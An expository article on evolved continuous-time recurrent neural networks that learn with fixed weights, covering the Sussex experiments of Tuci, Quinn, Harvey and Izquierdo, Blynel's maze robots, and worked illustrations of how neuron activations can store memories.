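# Learning without synaptic plasticity: the fixed-weight network experiments of Inman Harvey, Elio Tuci, Matt Quinn and Eduardo Izquierdo

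## How can a network learn if its connections never change?

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one neuron affects another. Most such networks learn by changing their weights. A fixed-weight network keeps every weight constant throughout the lifetime of the agent it controls. Between 2002 and 2008, Inman Harvey and colleagues at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to produce small fixed-weight networks that can still learn.

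Harvey belonged to the Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems Group at Sussex and had written a doctoral thesis on the artificial evolution of adaptive behaviour. Elio Tuci's doctoral work concerned how simple forms of learning evolve in artificial agents. Matt Quinn, also at Sussex, evolved teams of robots that settled their roles among themselves. Eduardo Izquierdo, who signed some papers as Izquierdo-Torres, took up the subject a few years later, first with Harvey and then also with Randall Beer of Indiana University, who has long studied the mathematics of the networks in question. Their papers appeared in this order:

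- Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002), in *Evolving fixed-weight networks for learning robots*, opened the series at a conference in Honolulu in May 2002.
- Tuci, Harvey and Quinn (2002), in *Evolving integrated controllers for autonomous learning robots using dynamic neural networks*, reported in August that a single network, with no division into modules, could control a robot in a simple learning task.
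- Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003), in *An evolutionary ecological approach to the study of learning behaviour*, gave the journal account, in *Adaptive Behavior*.
- Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey, in *Learning on a Continuum in Evolved Dynamical Node Networks*, moved in 2006 from a choice between two alternatives to a continuous range, with parental imprinting in birds as the model.
- Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey (2007), in *Hebbian Learning using Fixed Weight Evolved Dynamical 'Neural' Networks*, evolved networks that show Hebbian learning, in which the link between two things grows stronger when they are active together.
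- Izquierdo and Harvey (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, examined associative learning in an agent that acts in an environment.
- Izquierdo, Harvey and Beer, in *Associative learning on a continuum in evolved dynamical networks*, ended the series in 2008 with networks that learn to associate a temperature with food.

The *Adaptive Behavior* article appeared in an issue dated 2002 (volume 10, number 3/4), but later papers often cite it as 2003, so Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2002) and Tuci, Quinn and Harvey (2003) may be the same article.

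### The usual assumption

Ezequiel Di Paolo, another Sussex researcher, wrote in *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* that most models of learning rely on synaptic plasticity, in which activity changes the strength of connections. In these models, a brief period of change leaves static, lasting changes in the weights, which store what the network has learned. Di Paolo contrasted this with an older idea of W. Grey Walter, who built learning machines in the middle of the twentieth century and used an oscillation as the trace instead. Once a neutral stimulus and a significant one had occurred together, Walter's circuit kept oscillating, and the neutral stimulus and the ongoing oscillation were together enough to produce the response.

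A typical plastic network makes the standard picture concrete. Blynel and Floreano, in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, used several rules for changing weights, the plainest of which is

$$\Delta w = (1-w)\,x\,y$$

where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ that of the receiving neuron and $w$ the weight between them. When both neurons are active the weight grows, and the factor $(1-w)$ stops it from growing past 1. After each cycle of sensing and acting, the program adds a fraction of $\Delta w$ to the old weight.

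Part of the dispute is about words. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks, have often used "learning" for lasting weight changes and "memory" for activity that persists in a network with feedback. By that definition, no experiment could produce a fixed-weight learner. The Sussex experiments address a factual question that the definition does not settle, which is whether an agent's behaviour can change with experience, and stay changed, while its weights stay fixed. In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Harvey called a working robot of this kind an existence proof, because if it does the job without some ingredient, that ingredient is not essential. He added that animals need not do the job the same way.

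### The network model

The Sussex group used continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs. "Recurrent" means that the connections can form loops, so that a neuron's output can come back to it, directly or by way of other neurons. One differential equation describes each neuron:

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, roughly comparable to the electrical potential of a cell, and $dy_i/dt$ is its rate of change. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\sigma(y_j+\theta_j)$ is the output of neuron $j$. The bias $\theta_j$ shifts the level of activation at which that neuron switches on. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$; a positive weight excites and a negative one inhibits. The sum runs over all neurons,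 including neuron $i$ if it connects to itself. The term $I_i$ is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading.

The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how fast the neuron responds. Because of the term $-y_i$, activation decays without input, so engineers call such a unit a leaky integrator. After one time constant without input, about 37 per cent remains. Blynel and Floreano allowed time constants between 1 and 70 update steps. A neuron with a time constant of 1 follows its input almost immediately, while one with a time constant of 70 still holds more than a third of its activation 70 steps after the input stops, so a slow neuron already carries a fading record of its recent input.

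Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, described the CTRNN as arguably the simplest continuous-time model that captures the nonlinear dynamics and recurrent connections of nervous systems. Neuroscientists most often interpret its variables as the average firing rates of spiking neurons.

The difference between states and parameters explains how a network can learn with fixed weights. A state is a quantity that changes as the system runs, while a parameter stays constant. In a pendulum clock, the angle and speed of the pendulum are states, and the length of its rod is a parameter. In a CTRNN, the activations $y_i$ are states, and the weights, biases and time constants are parameters. In a plastic network, the weights are states too. Whatever an agent retains from its experience must be stored in some state, but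 mathematically that state doesn't have to be a weight.

Blynel and Floreano made much the same point. A neuron's influence on another depends on the product of its activation and the connection strength, so a modeller can make either factor vary over time, and to a first approximation the two kinds of model are equivalent. They suggested that reactive and learning-like behaviour might differ only in the time scales of the dynamics, an idea they credited to conversations with Harvey and Di Paolo. The equivalence is only approximate, though, because a network with fixed weights has fewer variables in which to store memories. Blynel and Floreano's own fixed-weight network for a learning task had 5 neurons and 55 connections, so letting its weights vary would give it 55 more variables.

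### One neuron that stores one bit

A single neuron is enough to show the principle. The following case is an illustration and does not come from the Sussex papers. Take one neuron with a connection to itself of weight 10 and a bias of −5:

$$\tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 10\,\sigma(y-5) + I$$

With no input, the activation stops changing when the leak, $y$, equals the feedback, $10\,\sigma(y-5)$. This happens at three values of $y$: about 0.07, exactly 5, and about 9.93. These are equilibrium points, states in which the network stays unless disturbed. The low and high ones are stable, so the activation returns to them after a small push. The middle one is unstable because, near $y=5$, a small rise in activation increases the feedback two and a half times as much as the leak. The activation then keeps rising until it reaches the high state. Similarly, after a small fall, it keeps falling until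 it reaches the low state.

Suppose the neuron starts in the low state, at 0.07, and receives an input of 3. Its activation passes the dividing line at 5 after about 2.9 time constants. If the input lasts for four time constants, the activation reaches roughly 9.6, then settles at 9.93 and stays there with no input. If the same input lasts for only two time constants, the activation reaches about 3.4 and then falls back to the low state. An input of −3 for four time constants returns a neuron from the high state to the low one.

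The strength of the input matters as well as its duration. A weak steady input raises the low equilibrium slightly but doesn't remove it, so the neuron stays low however long the input lasts. At an input of about 1.81, the low equilibrium merges with the unstable one. Above that value neither exists, so the activation can settle only in the high state.

The neuron's output is about 0.007 in the low state and 0.993 in the high state. If that output feeds a motor neuron, the same stimulus can produce one action before the pulse and a different one after it. The neuron has stored one bit through a change in its activation alone, while its self-connection stayed at 10 and its bias at −5.

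Learning requires more than storing a bit. The rest of the network has to deliver the right events to the storing neuron, block the wrong ones, and turn the stored value into suitable behaviour. Evolved networks also don't have to use such a switch. The network that Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey analysed in 2007 depends on an interaction between fast and slow neurons.

### What CTRNNs can do in principle

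A theorem suggests that the scope for such mechanisms is very wide. Harvey, like most of the literature, cited it from a 1993 article by Ken-ichi Funahashi and Yuichi Nakamura, who had also set out the proof a year earlier. A dynamical system, in the sense they used, is a set of variables with a rule that gives the rate of change of each from the present values of all. Funahashi and Nakamura (1992), in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems*, proved that for any such system with a smooth enough rule, any finite stretch of time $T$ and any margin of error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a CTRNN for which

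$$\max_{0 \le t \le T} |x(t) - u(t)| < \varepsilon$$

where $x(t)$ is the course of the original system and $u(t)$ that of the network's output neurons. The network has one output neuron for each variable of the original system, plus some number of hidden neurons.

This applies to learning because a plastic network and its learning rule together form a dynamical system whose variables include the weights. If the rule is smooth, some larger network with fixed weights can imitate that system, using activations in place of the changing weights.

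The theorem has limits. It does not give the number of hidden neurons needed, it requires the network to begin in a suitable state, and it holds only for a finite time and a bounded region of states. The proof also deals only with networks that receive no input, whereas a learner needs input. Later papers relaxed some of these conditions. Li, Ho and Chow (2005), in *Approximation of Dynamical Time-Variant Systems by Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the finite-time result to systems whose rule itself varies with time. Bishop, in *Time-Uniform Universal Approximation and Recurrent Neural Networks*, covered unlimited time and random inputs for recurrent networks that run in discrete steps, but only where the system to be imitated forgets its starting state at an exponential rate. The one-bit neuron, left alone, does not meet that condition because it stays high or low for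 ever depending on where it began, so Bishop's stronger guarantee does not cover durable memory of this kind.

More important for the Sussex experiments, the theorem proves that a suitable CTRNN exists but does not guarantee that evolution, or any other search, will find it.

### How evolution finds the weights

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot controllers by repeated selection and random variation instead of by hand. The usual procedure, as Harvey described it, starts with a population of random genotypes, which are strings of artificial DNA, often just 0s and 1s. A fixed mapping turns each genotype into a network. The experimenter runs each network in a real or simulated robot and gives it a fitness score for how well it did. The better scorers become parents of the next generation. Their offspring inherit the genotypes with a few random changes, or mutations, and usually some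 mixing between parents, and the cycle repeats.

Blynel and Floreano's learning task shows the scale of such a search. A simulated robot moved back and forth along a line with a light at one end and a black stripe at the other. A reward area at one end moved to the other after three of the six trials. Each of the five neurons needed 13 numbers (a time constant, a bias and 11 weights), and each number took 5 bits, giving a 325-bit genotype with nearly $10^{98}$ possible values. A run tested 100 controllers in each of 100 generations. The best 20 were copied five times each, with a 2 per cent chance of flipping each bit, but one copy of the best controller was kept unchanged. Over ten runs, fitness levelled off within about 40 generations. Blynel and Floreano described how the evolved robot first went left, where the reward was. After the switch it went left again, received no reward signal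 and turned round. On the remaining trials it went straight to the right.

The behaviour that evolves depends heavily on the choice of score. Harvey gave the example of a robot meant to cross a crowded floor without collisions. If the score is distance travelled, evolution tends to produce robots that spin rapidly in a tight circle. Blynel and Floreano guarded against a similar shortcut. Their formula amounts to doubling either the time a robot spent in the reward area when that area was on the left or the time it spent there when the area was on the right, whichever was smaller, so a robot that always went left scored nothing.

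The robot never receives its fitness score. The experimenter computes the score and uses it only to choose parents, and Harvey stressed that later generations succeed only if suitable behaviour is part of their inherited nature. Blynel and Floreano's robot did have a floor sensor that switched on inside the reward area, but this was only one of six sensory inputs, and the network had to evolve to use it. Blynel and Floreano also reset all activations to zero before each new block of six trials. The robot therefore had to find out where the reward was from its own sensors during that block, and retain this information between trials in the activations of five neurons.

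## What did the robots of Tuci, Quinn and Harvey learn?

The Sussex group took up a problem that an earlier attempt had failed to solve. In 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, tried to evolve CTRNNs that learn with fixed weights. They succeeded at one of two tasks, in which a network had to produce short sequences of 0s and 1s, guided by a reinforcement signal, an input that marks what a learner has done as good or bad. Here the signal was an input neuron whose value switched between 0 and 1. Yamauchi and Beer analysed the evolved networks and, as Blynel and Floreano recount, found that the signal changed the course of the activations, which produced the required sequence. They compared the task to a rat running through a maze and making a series of left or right choices.

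In the other task a simulated agent had to use a landmark to find a goal. Yamauchi and Beer wanted an integrated controller, a single network that handles all of an agent's behaviour, but, according to Tuci and colleagues, failed to evolve one. Yamauchi and Beer then divided the controller into modules and evolved each separately. They also hard-wired the reinforcement signal, so the agent did not have to evolve a way of telling success from failure.

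Both measures weaken the result as evidence about learning. The researchers had decided in advance how to divide the agent's behaviour into separate kinds and what would count as success. Tuci and colleagues call the division arbitrary. After 1994 it was still unclear whether one undivided network with fixed weights could do the whole task, or whether evolution could find such a network if it existed.

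### One network and a changing landmark

Tuci, Quinn and Harvey extended the landmark task, using a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot that many laboratories used at the time. Blynel, who worked on similar robots in Lausanne during the same period, writes in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots* that the robot sometimes had to approach a light and sometimes had to avoid it, depending on where the reward zone lay. Harvey adds that the relation between the visual landmark and the goal changed at unexpected intervals, so the robot had to learn it and later relearn it.

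Suppose that the goal lies beside the light. A purely reactive robot, whose movements depend only on its present sensor readings, can succeed by steering towards the light. Then the relation reverses, so that approaching the light takes the robot away from the goal, although the light looks the same as before. No signal marks the change, so the robot can discover it only by approaching the light and failing to find the goal. It then has to avoid the light on later attempts until the relation reverses again.

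The same view of the light therefore has to lead to opposite movements when the robot chooses. If the robot starts each attempt from the same position, the difference must come from the activations of its neurons.

Tuci and colleagues showed that an integrated network of leaky-integrator neurons with fixed weights can meet these demands. It combined reactive and learned behaviour without hand-designed modules or an external reinforcement signal. They considered their work only the second application of evolutionary robotics to this problem, and the first successful one. Di Paolo cited the work in *Evolving spike timing dependent plasticity for single trial learning in robots* as a challenge to the view that learning ends in a static set of changed weights. He described such networks as lacking synaptic plasticity but keeping enough "dynamic plasticity" for their responses to depend on their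 history.

The absence of modules mattered to the group beyond this one task. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, gave the study of the origins of learning as one of three examples of what the method can do for the science of cognition. They valued artificial evolution because it can produce whole systems, from sensors to motors, with few of the designer's prejudices built in. A designer who added a learning module would be building in such a prejudice by assuming that learning is a separate activity with its own machinery.

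### What served as reinforcement

Tuci and colleagues wrote that their controller "benefits from its own reinforcement signal", but the robot still needed information about success from its sensors. If its sensor readings had been the same whether or not it reached the goal, its activations would have followed the same course in both cases, and it could not have discovered that the relation had changed.

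The Sussex group gave the robots no input that they had defined beforehand as good or bad. Evolution had to produce a network in which a certain sensor reading, in certain circumstances, changed what the robot did on later attempts. The reading then works as reinforcement for that network, although it might have no lasting effect on another.

Blynel and Floreano called the output of their floor sensor a reinforcement signal, although it entered the network like any other input. In conventional reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm uses the reward to calculate how to change the learner.

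A critic could object that this differs little from a hard-wired signal, because the designer still chose a sensor that is on in exactly the right place. That seems fair for the floor sensor. But animals also have senses that respond to food, and a taste for sugar is still an animal's own even though its ancestors' survival depended on it. Selection determined how the network uses the sensor that the designer supplied.

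### When does learning evolve?

Tuci and colleagues wanted to show that a fixed-weight robot can learn, and also to study the conditions under which learning evolves. They argued that their model suited the second aim because the circumstances of evolution and the environment, rather than a designer's plan, shaped the controller's structure. They drew on an ecological approach to animal learning, which treats learning as a species' adaptation to its niche. Biologists have found this approach hard to test, but in a simulation an experimenter can change the environment and run evolution again.

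A small calculation, which does not come from the Sussex papers, shows why a useful capacity to learn may still fail to evolve. Suppose that a robot makes its attempts in blocks of $n$. In each block the goal lies beside the light with probability $p$ and away from it otherwise, and the relation stays the same until the block ends. A robot that always approaches the light succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its attempts. A learner approaches the light on the first attempt of each block and then does whatever that attempt showed to be right, so on average it succeeds in a fraction $(n-1+p)/n$. The learner's advantage is

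$$\frac{n-1+p}{n} - p = \frac{(n-1)(1-p)}{n}$$

Learning gives no advantage if the relation is drawn again for every attempt ($n=1$), because experience is then useless, or if the goal is always beside the light ($p=1$), because there is then nothing to learn. Between these extremes, learning helps. For example, with $p=0.8$ and $n=10$, the learner succeeds in 98 per cent of its attempts, while the robot that always approaches the light succeeds in 80 per cent.

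Evolution has to reach the learner by way of mutations, though. Take a robot that has acquired the ability to avoid the light but has no memory to guide it, so that it avoids the light at random on a fraction $q$ of its attempts. Its rate of success is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

which is $0.8 - 0.6q$ when $p = 0.8$. The more often this robot avoids the light, the worse it does. Selection therefore removes the ability to avoid the light, although a learner would need exactly that ability. If the two relations are equally common, the rate is one half whatever the value of $q$, and selection is indifferent.

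Tuci's doctoral simulations suggested a similar difficulty, that ecological factors might prevent selection from favouring elements of the "learning machinery" even when a variable environment makes them potentially useful. So a species' failure to learn something is weak evidence that learning it would bring no benefit. In other simulations, he looked for features of the controller and of the learning situation that help learning to evolve. He presented such work in a seminar at IRIDIA, a research laboratory in Brussels, as a complement to the study of learning in natural systems.

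Blynel criticised Tuci and colleagues for needing a "very complex and task specific" fitness function. He suspected that the task made the search hard because the robot had to use the same sense for two opposite behaviours, approaching the light and avoiding it. A detailed fitness function can make such a search easier by rewarding partial progress, so it may have supplied some of the guidance that Yamauchi and Beer had put into their modules. The central claim still holds because the finished network is undivided, whatever selection pressure shaped it. But the criticism does count against any suggestion that this kind of learning evolves readily without much help.

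### A maze with poison in it

Blynel ran his next experiment alone. He kept the score simple and designed the environment so that learning would raise it. A simulated Khepera moved through a T-shaped maze with a reward zone in either the left or the right arm. The zone stayed in the same arm for a block of five trials, and each robot went through four blocks, two for each arm. The activations returned to zero only between blocks, as they had on the straight track.

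The first trial of a block lasted 360 steps, enough to search the whole maze. The other four lasted 180 steps, and in these a poison zone in the arm opposite the reward zone killed any robot that touched it. A robot's score was the number of trials, out of 20, in which it ended in the reward zone.

The network had four hidden neurons, two motor neurons and 66 connections. It received four inputs from proximity sensors and one from the floor sensor. Blynel ran evolution ten times, each time with 200 controllers for 200 generations. In six runs the best robot scored the full 20, and in the other four the best score was around 16. A robot without memory could expect about 12, because it could find the reward by searching in all four first trials but would have an even chance of running into the poison in each of the other 16. So even the weaker runs probably produced some learning.

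One of the fully successful robots turned right by default. When the reward was on the right, it went straight there in all five trials. When the reward was on the left, it searched the maze in the first trial until it found the reward, and stayed there. It then turned left at the junction in each of the next four trials.

Blynel also found where this robot stored the information. During the first trial, three of the hidden neurons behaved much the same whichever arm held the reward. The fourth ended the trial with an activation of −1.27 if the reward was on the left and 2.11 if it was on the right. The robot reached the reward and received the floor signal in both cases, but the signal raised the neuron's activity only in the right arm, so its effect depended on what else was happening in the network.

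To test whether this neuron controlled the turn, Blynel started the robot 51 times, setting the neuron's activation to values from −2.5 to 2.5 and all other activations to zero. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1. A single activation was enough to carry the result of the search into later trials, much like the one-neuron memory described earlier. Blynel concluded that an agent can succeed without building a map, at least in environments this simple.

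### What the plastic networks did better

Blynel and Floreano had already compared fixed-weight networks with plastic ones on their straight track. In the plastic networks, evolution set only the sign of each neuron's outgoing connections and the rule and rate by which its incoming connections changed. The weights started each block at small random values. Only one of ten evolutionary runs produced plastic robots that solved the task reliably. In the other nine, success depended on the robot's starting position and initial random weights.

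In a second task, the plastic networks had the advantage instead. The robot had to drive over a black area to switch on a light and then stay under the light. Both kinds of network evolved to do this in an arena with white walls. Blynel and Floreano then tested the best robot from each run with darker walls, which reflect less infrared and so look further away to the robot's proximity sensors. The fixed-weight robots completed the sequence in a third of the trials with grey walls and in one out of 20 with black walls. The plastic robots still completed it but took longer. When Blynel and Floreano transferred the controllers to a physical Khepera, the plastic networks performed almost as well, while the fixed-weight robots followed shadows or spun round and bumped into walls.

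These failures show how narrow the learning was. The fixed-weight robots could learn which end of a track held the reward, because evolution had exposed them to that uncertainty in every generation, but they could not adjust to sensors that behaved in a new way. The plastic networks had practice at adjusting, because they had to develop even obstacle avoidance from scratch in each block.

This doesn't show that fixed weights were the cause. No fixed-weight robot had met a dark wall during its evolution, and selection can't favour an ability that is never used. Blynel and Floreano also noted that the sensory neurons of the plastic networks were connected to each other, which may have helped those networks regardless of plasticity. A fairer test would vary the brightness of the walls while the networks evolve.

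### Did the robots only switch between two inborn strategies?

A sceptic can accept all the results so far and still deny that the robots learned anything, because evolution had supplied both behaviours (approach and avoidance, or a left turn and a right turn) and experience merely selected one. Blynel's analysis seems to support this view, since he could replace the robot's entire first trial by setting one number. If learning means acquiring a behaviour the agent did not have before, none of these robots learned.

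On his home page, Harvey listed careless use of the word "learning" among his pet hates, but he was willing to apply the word to plants. Some sun-seeking flowers turn overnight to face the expected direction of sunrise, and Harvey cited experiments in which plants took a couple of days to learn a new direction. Anyone who thinks this use of the word is too broad will probably also doubt that the robots learned.

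The objection is weaker than it appears. Blynel and Floreano describe the behavioural idea of learning as acquiring and retaining new knowledge or skills. The robots acquired no new skill, but they did acquire knowledge in a modest sense. The reward could be in either arm of the maze, and the robot's genotype was the same in both cases, so the genotype could not specify which arm held the reward. To score 20, the robot had to find that out in the maze and remember it. Psychologists say that a rat learns which arm of a T-maze holds the food, although the rat could already turn both ways before the experiment.

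The strongest reply to the objection is that the best plastic robots on Blynel and Floreano's track behaved much like the fixed-weight ones. Their weights changed, but they too ended up choosing between two directions. If the plastic robots learned, so did the fixed-weight ones. If neither did, the task was too simple, and the objection has no bearing on whether learning requires changes in weights.

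The remaining part of the objection concerns scale. One activation that is either high or low can separate two cases, and evolution can prepare a response for each. It is much less obvious that the same approach would work when there are too many cases for evolution to prepare a separate response to each. Blynel and Floreano remarked that it is hard to find learning problems that demand more than minimal cognition yet are simple enough to analyse. A choice between two alternatives is easy to analyse, but it can't show whether the approach scales. To test that, the robot or network has to learn a value that can lie anywhere on a continuous range, which is the kind of task Izquierdo and Harvey turned to next.

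## How can a fixed-weight network show Hebbian learning?

Hebbian learning is an awkward thing to ask of a fixed-weight network, because the usual definition is a rule for changing weights. The rule takes its name from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Montague and Sejnowski (1994), in *Predictive Brain*, give a simple version, in which the change in a connection's strength is the product of a learning rate and two activities:

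$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$$

Here $\eta$ is the fixed learning rate, and $x$ and $y$ are again the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. Montague and Sejnowski call such a rule local because it uses only signals available at the connection itself. Gerstner (2011) describes this general kind of change in synaptic strength as the presumed basis of learning in the brain.

For example, suppose a neuron becomes active ($y=1$) when its total input exceeds 1. Food excites it through a weight of 1.5 and warmth through a weight of 0. With $\eta = 0.25$, each joint presentation of food and warmth adds 0.25 to the warmth weight, so after five presentations that weight is 1.25 and warmth alone activates the neuron. Presenting only warmth from the start would not have changed the warmth weight, however often it occurred, because the neuron would have stayed inactive and the product would have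 been zero. Presenting only food would not have changed it either, because $x$ would have been zero.

Without seeing the weights, an observer would still notice that the response to warmth depends on whether warmth and food have occurred together. The observer could test a fixed-weight network for the same dependence.

### Fast neurons and slow neurons

Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey evolved small CTRNNs to show Hebbian learning, then analysed the best and smallest network that succeeded. They traced its learning to an interaction between neurons with different time constants. Activity in the fast neurons altered the slow ones. The slow neurons acted as a parameter for the fast neurons, changing how the fast neurons behaved near their equilibrium points.

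A neuron's activation is a state, but it can act as a parameter for a much faster neuron. Suppose a fast neuron has a time constant of 1 and a slow one has a time constant of 100. In five units of time, the fast neuron covers more than 99 per cent of the distance to its equilibrium, while the slow neuron covers less than 5 per cent of its own. The slow neuron's output is therefore nearly constant over that period, and adding it to the fast neuron's input has the same effect as changing the fast neuron's bias.

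That shift can change how strongly the fast neuron responds. The slope of the logistic function is $\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is about 0.018 at $x=-4$ and 0.25 at $x=0$. As a hypothetical example, not the evolved circuit, suppose a slow neuron shifts a fast one from −4 to 0. An additional input of 0.1 would raise the fast neuron's output by about 0.002 before the shift and about 0.025 after it. The connection's weight is unchanged, but a very small input through it now has roughly the effect it would have had before the shift if the weight had been 14 times larger.

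### A circuit that learns an association

For the response to strengthen only after two stimuli have occurred together, the slow neuron has to respond to their coincidence. The following circuit illustrates one way to do this with fixed weights, but the evolved networks may do it differently.

A fast neuron, the detector, has a bias of −9, and each of two stimuli adds 6 to its input. Its output is close to zero with no stimulus, about 0.05 with one and about 0.95 with both. For stimuli that are either on or off, this is a fair approximation to the product $xy$. The detector excites a slow neuron with a time constant of 100 through a fixed weight of 8. If $s$ is the slow neuron's activation and $d$ the detector's output, then

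$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 0.08\,d - 0.01\,s$$

Since $d$ is roughly $xy$, this is a Hebbian rule with a learning rate of 0.08 and a forgetting term. But the variable that grows is an activation, and none of the weights change.

If both stimuli are on for 200 units of time, $s$ rises to about 6.6, whereas a single stimulus of the same length raises it only to about 0.3. With a bias of −3.5, the slow neuron's output is high in the first case and low in the second. A connection of suitable fixed weight then raises a third neuron, which produces the response, from −4 to about 0 after the joint presentation, but leaves it close to −4 after a single stimulus. After the joint presentation, either stimulus alone has a much larger effect on the response than before.

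This memory fades after the stimuli end. After about 63 units, the slow neuron's output has fallen to one half, and the response is still about six times as strong as before training. After 200 units, the memory is almost gone. Longer training extends it only slightly, because $s$ can never exceed about 7.6 in this circuit, and even from that level the output falls to one half after 78 units. To remember for longer, the network needs a slower neuron, or a feedback loop that holds the activation up, as in the one-neuron memory described earlier.

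A plastic network can also strengthen one connection at a time, whereas a slow neuron that shifts a fast one changes the fast neuron's response to all its inputs. For warmth to gain influence while light does not, the two signals have to pass through different neurons, so a fixed-weight network needs more neurons as the number of separate associations grows. The shift also raises the fast neuron's output when no stimulus is present, from about 0.02 to 0.5, and the rest of the network has to compensate.

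*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review mostly about synapses, treats changes in the gain and bias of neurons as a well-studied form of non-synaptic learning. Gain is the steepness of a neuron's response. In the illustration, changing the bias also changes the effective gain, because the logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends.

### What happens near an equilibrium point

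A change in slope has further effects if the fast neuron excites itself. Suppose that its self-connection has weight $w$ and that a small disturbance moves its activation by $\delta$ from an equilibrium point. To a good approximation,

$$\tau\frac{d\delta}{dt} = -(1 - w\sigma')\,\delta + I$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function at that equilibrium and $I$ is a small additional input. The factor $1-w\sigma'$ sets both how quickly the neuron returns after a disturbance and how far a steady input moves it.

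With $w=3$, the factor is about 0.95 when the neuron rests at −4 and 0.25 when it rests at 0. At −4 the neuron recovers almost as quickly as one without feedback. At 0 it takes about four times as long, and a steady small input moves its activation four times as far. Because the output curve is also steeper at 0, the neuron's output responds about 54 times as strongly there as at −4. So the slow neuron can change both how long a response lasts and how large it is.

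If $w$ is greater than 4, the factor is negative at 0, so the equilibrium there is unstable and a stable one appears on either side of it. A gradual change in a slow neuron can then turn a fast neuron with one resting state into one with two. Mathematicians call this qualitative change a bifurcation. Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey analysed the local behaviour around equilibrium points, and the equation for $\delta$ describes the simplest form of that behaviour.

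### An agent that has to change its mind

An association that an animal can't later replace is of limited use, because food moves. In the second paper of 2007, Izquierdo and Harvey evolved agents that search for food and associate it with one of two temperatures, depending on their experience. The agents also had to learn a new association later in life. Izquierdo and Harvey presented this relearning as an extension of previous work, although Harvey had described the landmark robots of 2002 as having to relearn too.

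The simplest Hebbian rule has trouble with relearning. In the warmth and food example, suppose the food moves to a cold place after the warmth weight has reached 1.25. Five joint presentations of food and cold raise the cold weight to 1.25 too. The warmth weight does not fall, because the product $xy$ is never negative when activities are 0 or more. Both temperatures now activate the neuron, and the weights don't show which association is current. Modellers therefore often add a term that weakens a connection under some conditions.

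The slow neuron in the illustration loses its stored association by itself, so a new one can form. But it loses the association equally fast when the food has not moved. A two-state switch like the one-neuron memory avoids this problem, provided that food in the warm pushes it up and food in the cold pushes it down.

The task required either classical or instrumental conditioning. In classical conditioning, one event predicts another whatever the animal does, as a sound predicted food for Pavlov's dogs. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as when a rat presses a lever for food. The distinction is less sharp for an agent that moves, because its movements determine which temperatures it encounters and whether it reaches food.

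For this reason Izquierdo and Harvey explained the best agent's behaviour through the dynamics of agent and environment together. In general terms, such an analysis uses two linked equations:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A(x, S(e)), \qquad \frac{de}{dt} = E(e, M(x))$$

The first equation gives the change in the agent's internal state $x$, which depends on what its sensors $S$ pick up from the environment $e$. The second equation gives the change in the environment, including the agent's position, which depends on the agent's motor output $M$. The environment can therefore hold part of the record of past events. An agent that has found food in a warm place and stays there is in the right place whether or not its neurons retain anything. To test what the network itself has retained, an experimenter has to move the agent or give it a new choice.

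Izquierdo and Harvey cited a 1975 study by Hedgecock and Russell of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which moves towards the temperature at which it has been living. Many biologists have interpreted this as a learned association between temperature and food, but experimenters reported in 2007 that they had found no evidence that the worm's long-term change in preference requires an association with food. There is no such doubt about the artificial agent, because its task was built around food.

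### From two temperatures to a continuous range

An experiment with two temperatures still covers only two cases. Izquierdo-Torres and Harvey had already observed in 2006 that researchers had evolved only agents that behave differently in a discrete number of situations, usually two, whereas many discriminations in nature involve a continuum.

Their example was parental imprinting, in which a young bird learns to recognise its parent soon after hatching. Parents vary continuously in appearance, and the chick's genes can't specify every possible parent. *Publications by Inman Harvey* (Harvey, 2024) lists a 2005 workshop paper on an imprinting scenario, which dealt with discriminating between multiple possible environments. The 2006 paper analysed an agent evolved to succeed at an abstract version of imprinting, and presented it as the first published example of this kind of learning on a continuum.

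Two years later Izquierdo and colleagues compared discrete and continuous versions of a task in which CTRNNs without synaptic plasticity had to associate a temperature with food. The temperature came from a discrete set in one version and could lie anywhere in a range in the other. They wanted to find out whether the approach extends to continuous tasks and how the networks that succeed at them work.

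The most successful networks on the discrete version behaved internally like finite state machines. A finite state machine has a fixed number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of present state and input. A machine for two temperatures needs only two memory states, which could be called "seek warmth" and "seek cold". Food in the cold switches the machine to "seek cold", food in the warm switches it to "seek warmth", and a temperature without food leaves the state unchanged. The activations in a CTRNN vary continuously, but if they always settle between stimuli near one of a few points, those points can serve as the machine's states.

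Izquierdo and colleagues could not extract a finite state machine from the networks evolved on the full range, and instead extracted what they called a continuous state machine. Like a finite state machine, it has a rule that gives the next state from the present state and the input, but its state can take any value within a range. In the simplest imaginable case, the state after a meal is a number corresponding to the food's temperature, and slightly warmer food leaves a slightly higher number.

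The successful extraction of a continuous state machine makes it less likely that a failure to extract a finite one means only that it had too many states to find. The result also largely answers the objection that fixed-weight robots merely switch between inborn strategies, since evolution can't have stored a separate response for each of infinitely many temperatures. But temperature is a single quantity, and the result gives no reason to expect the same success with something like a face, which varies in many ways at once.

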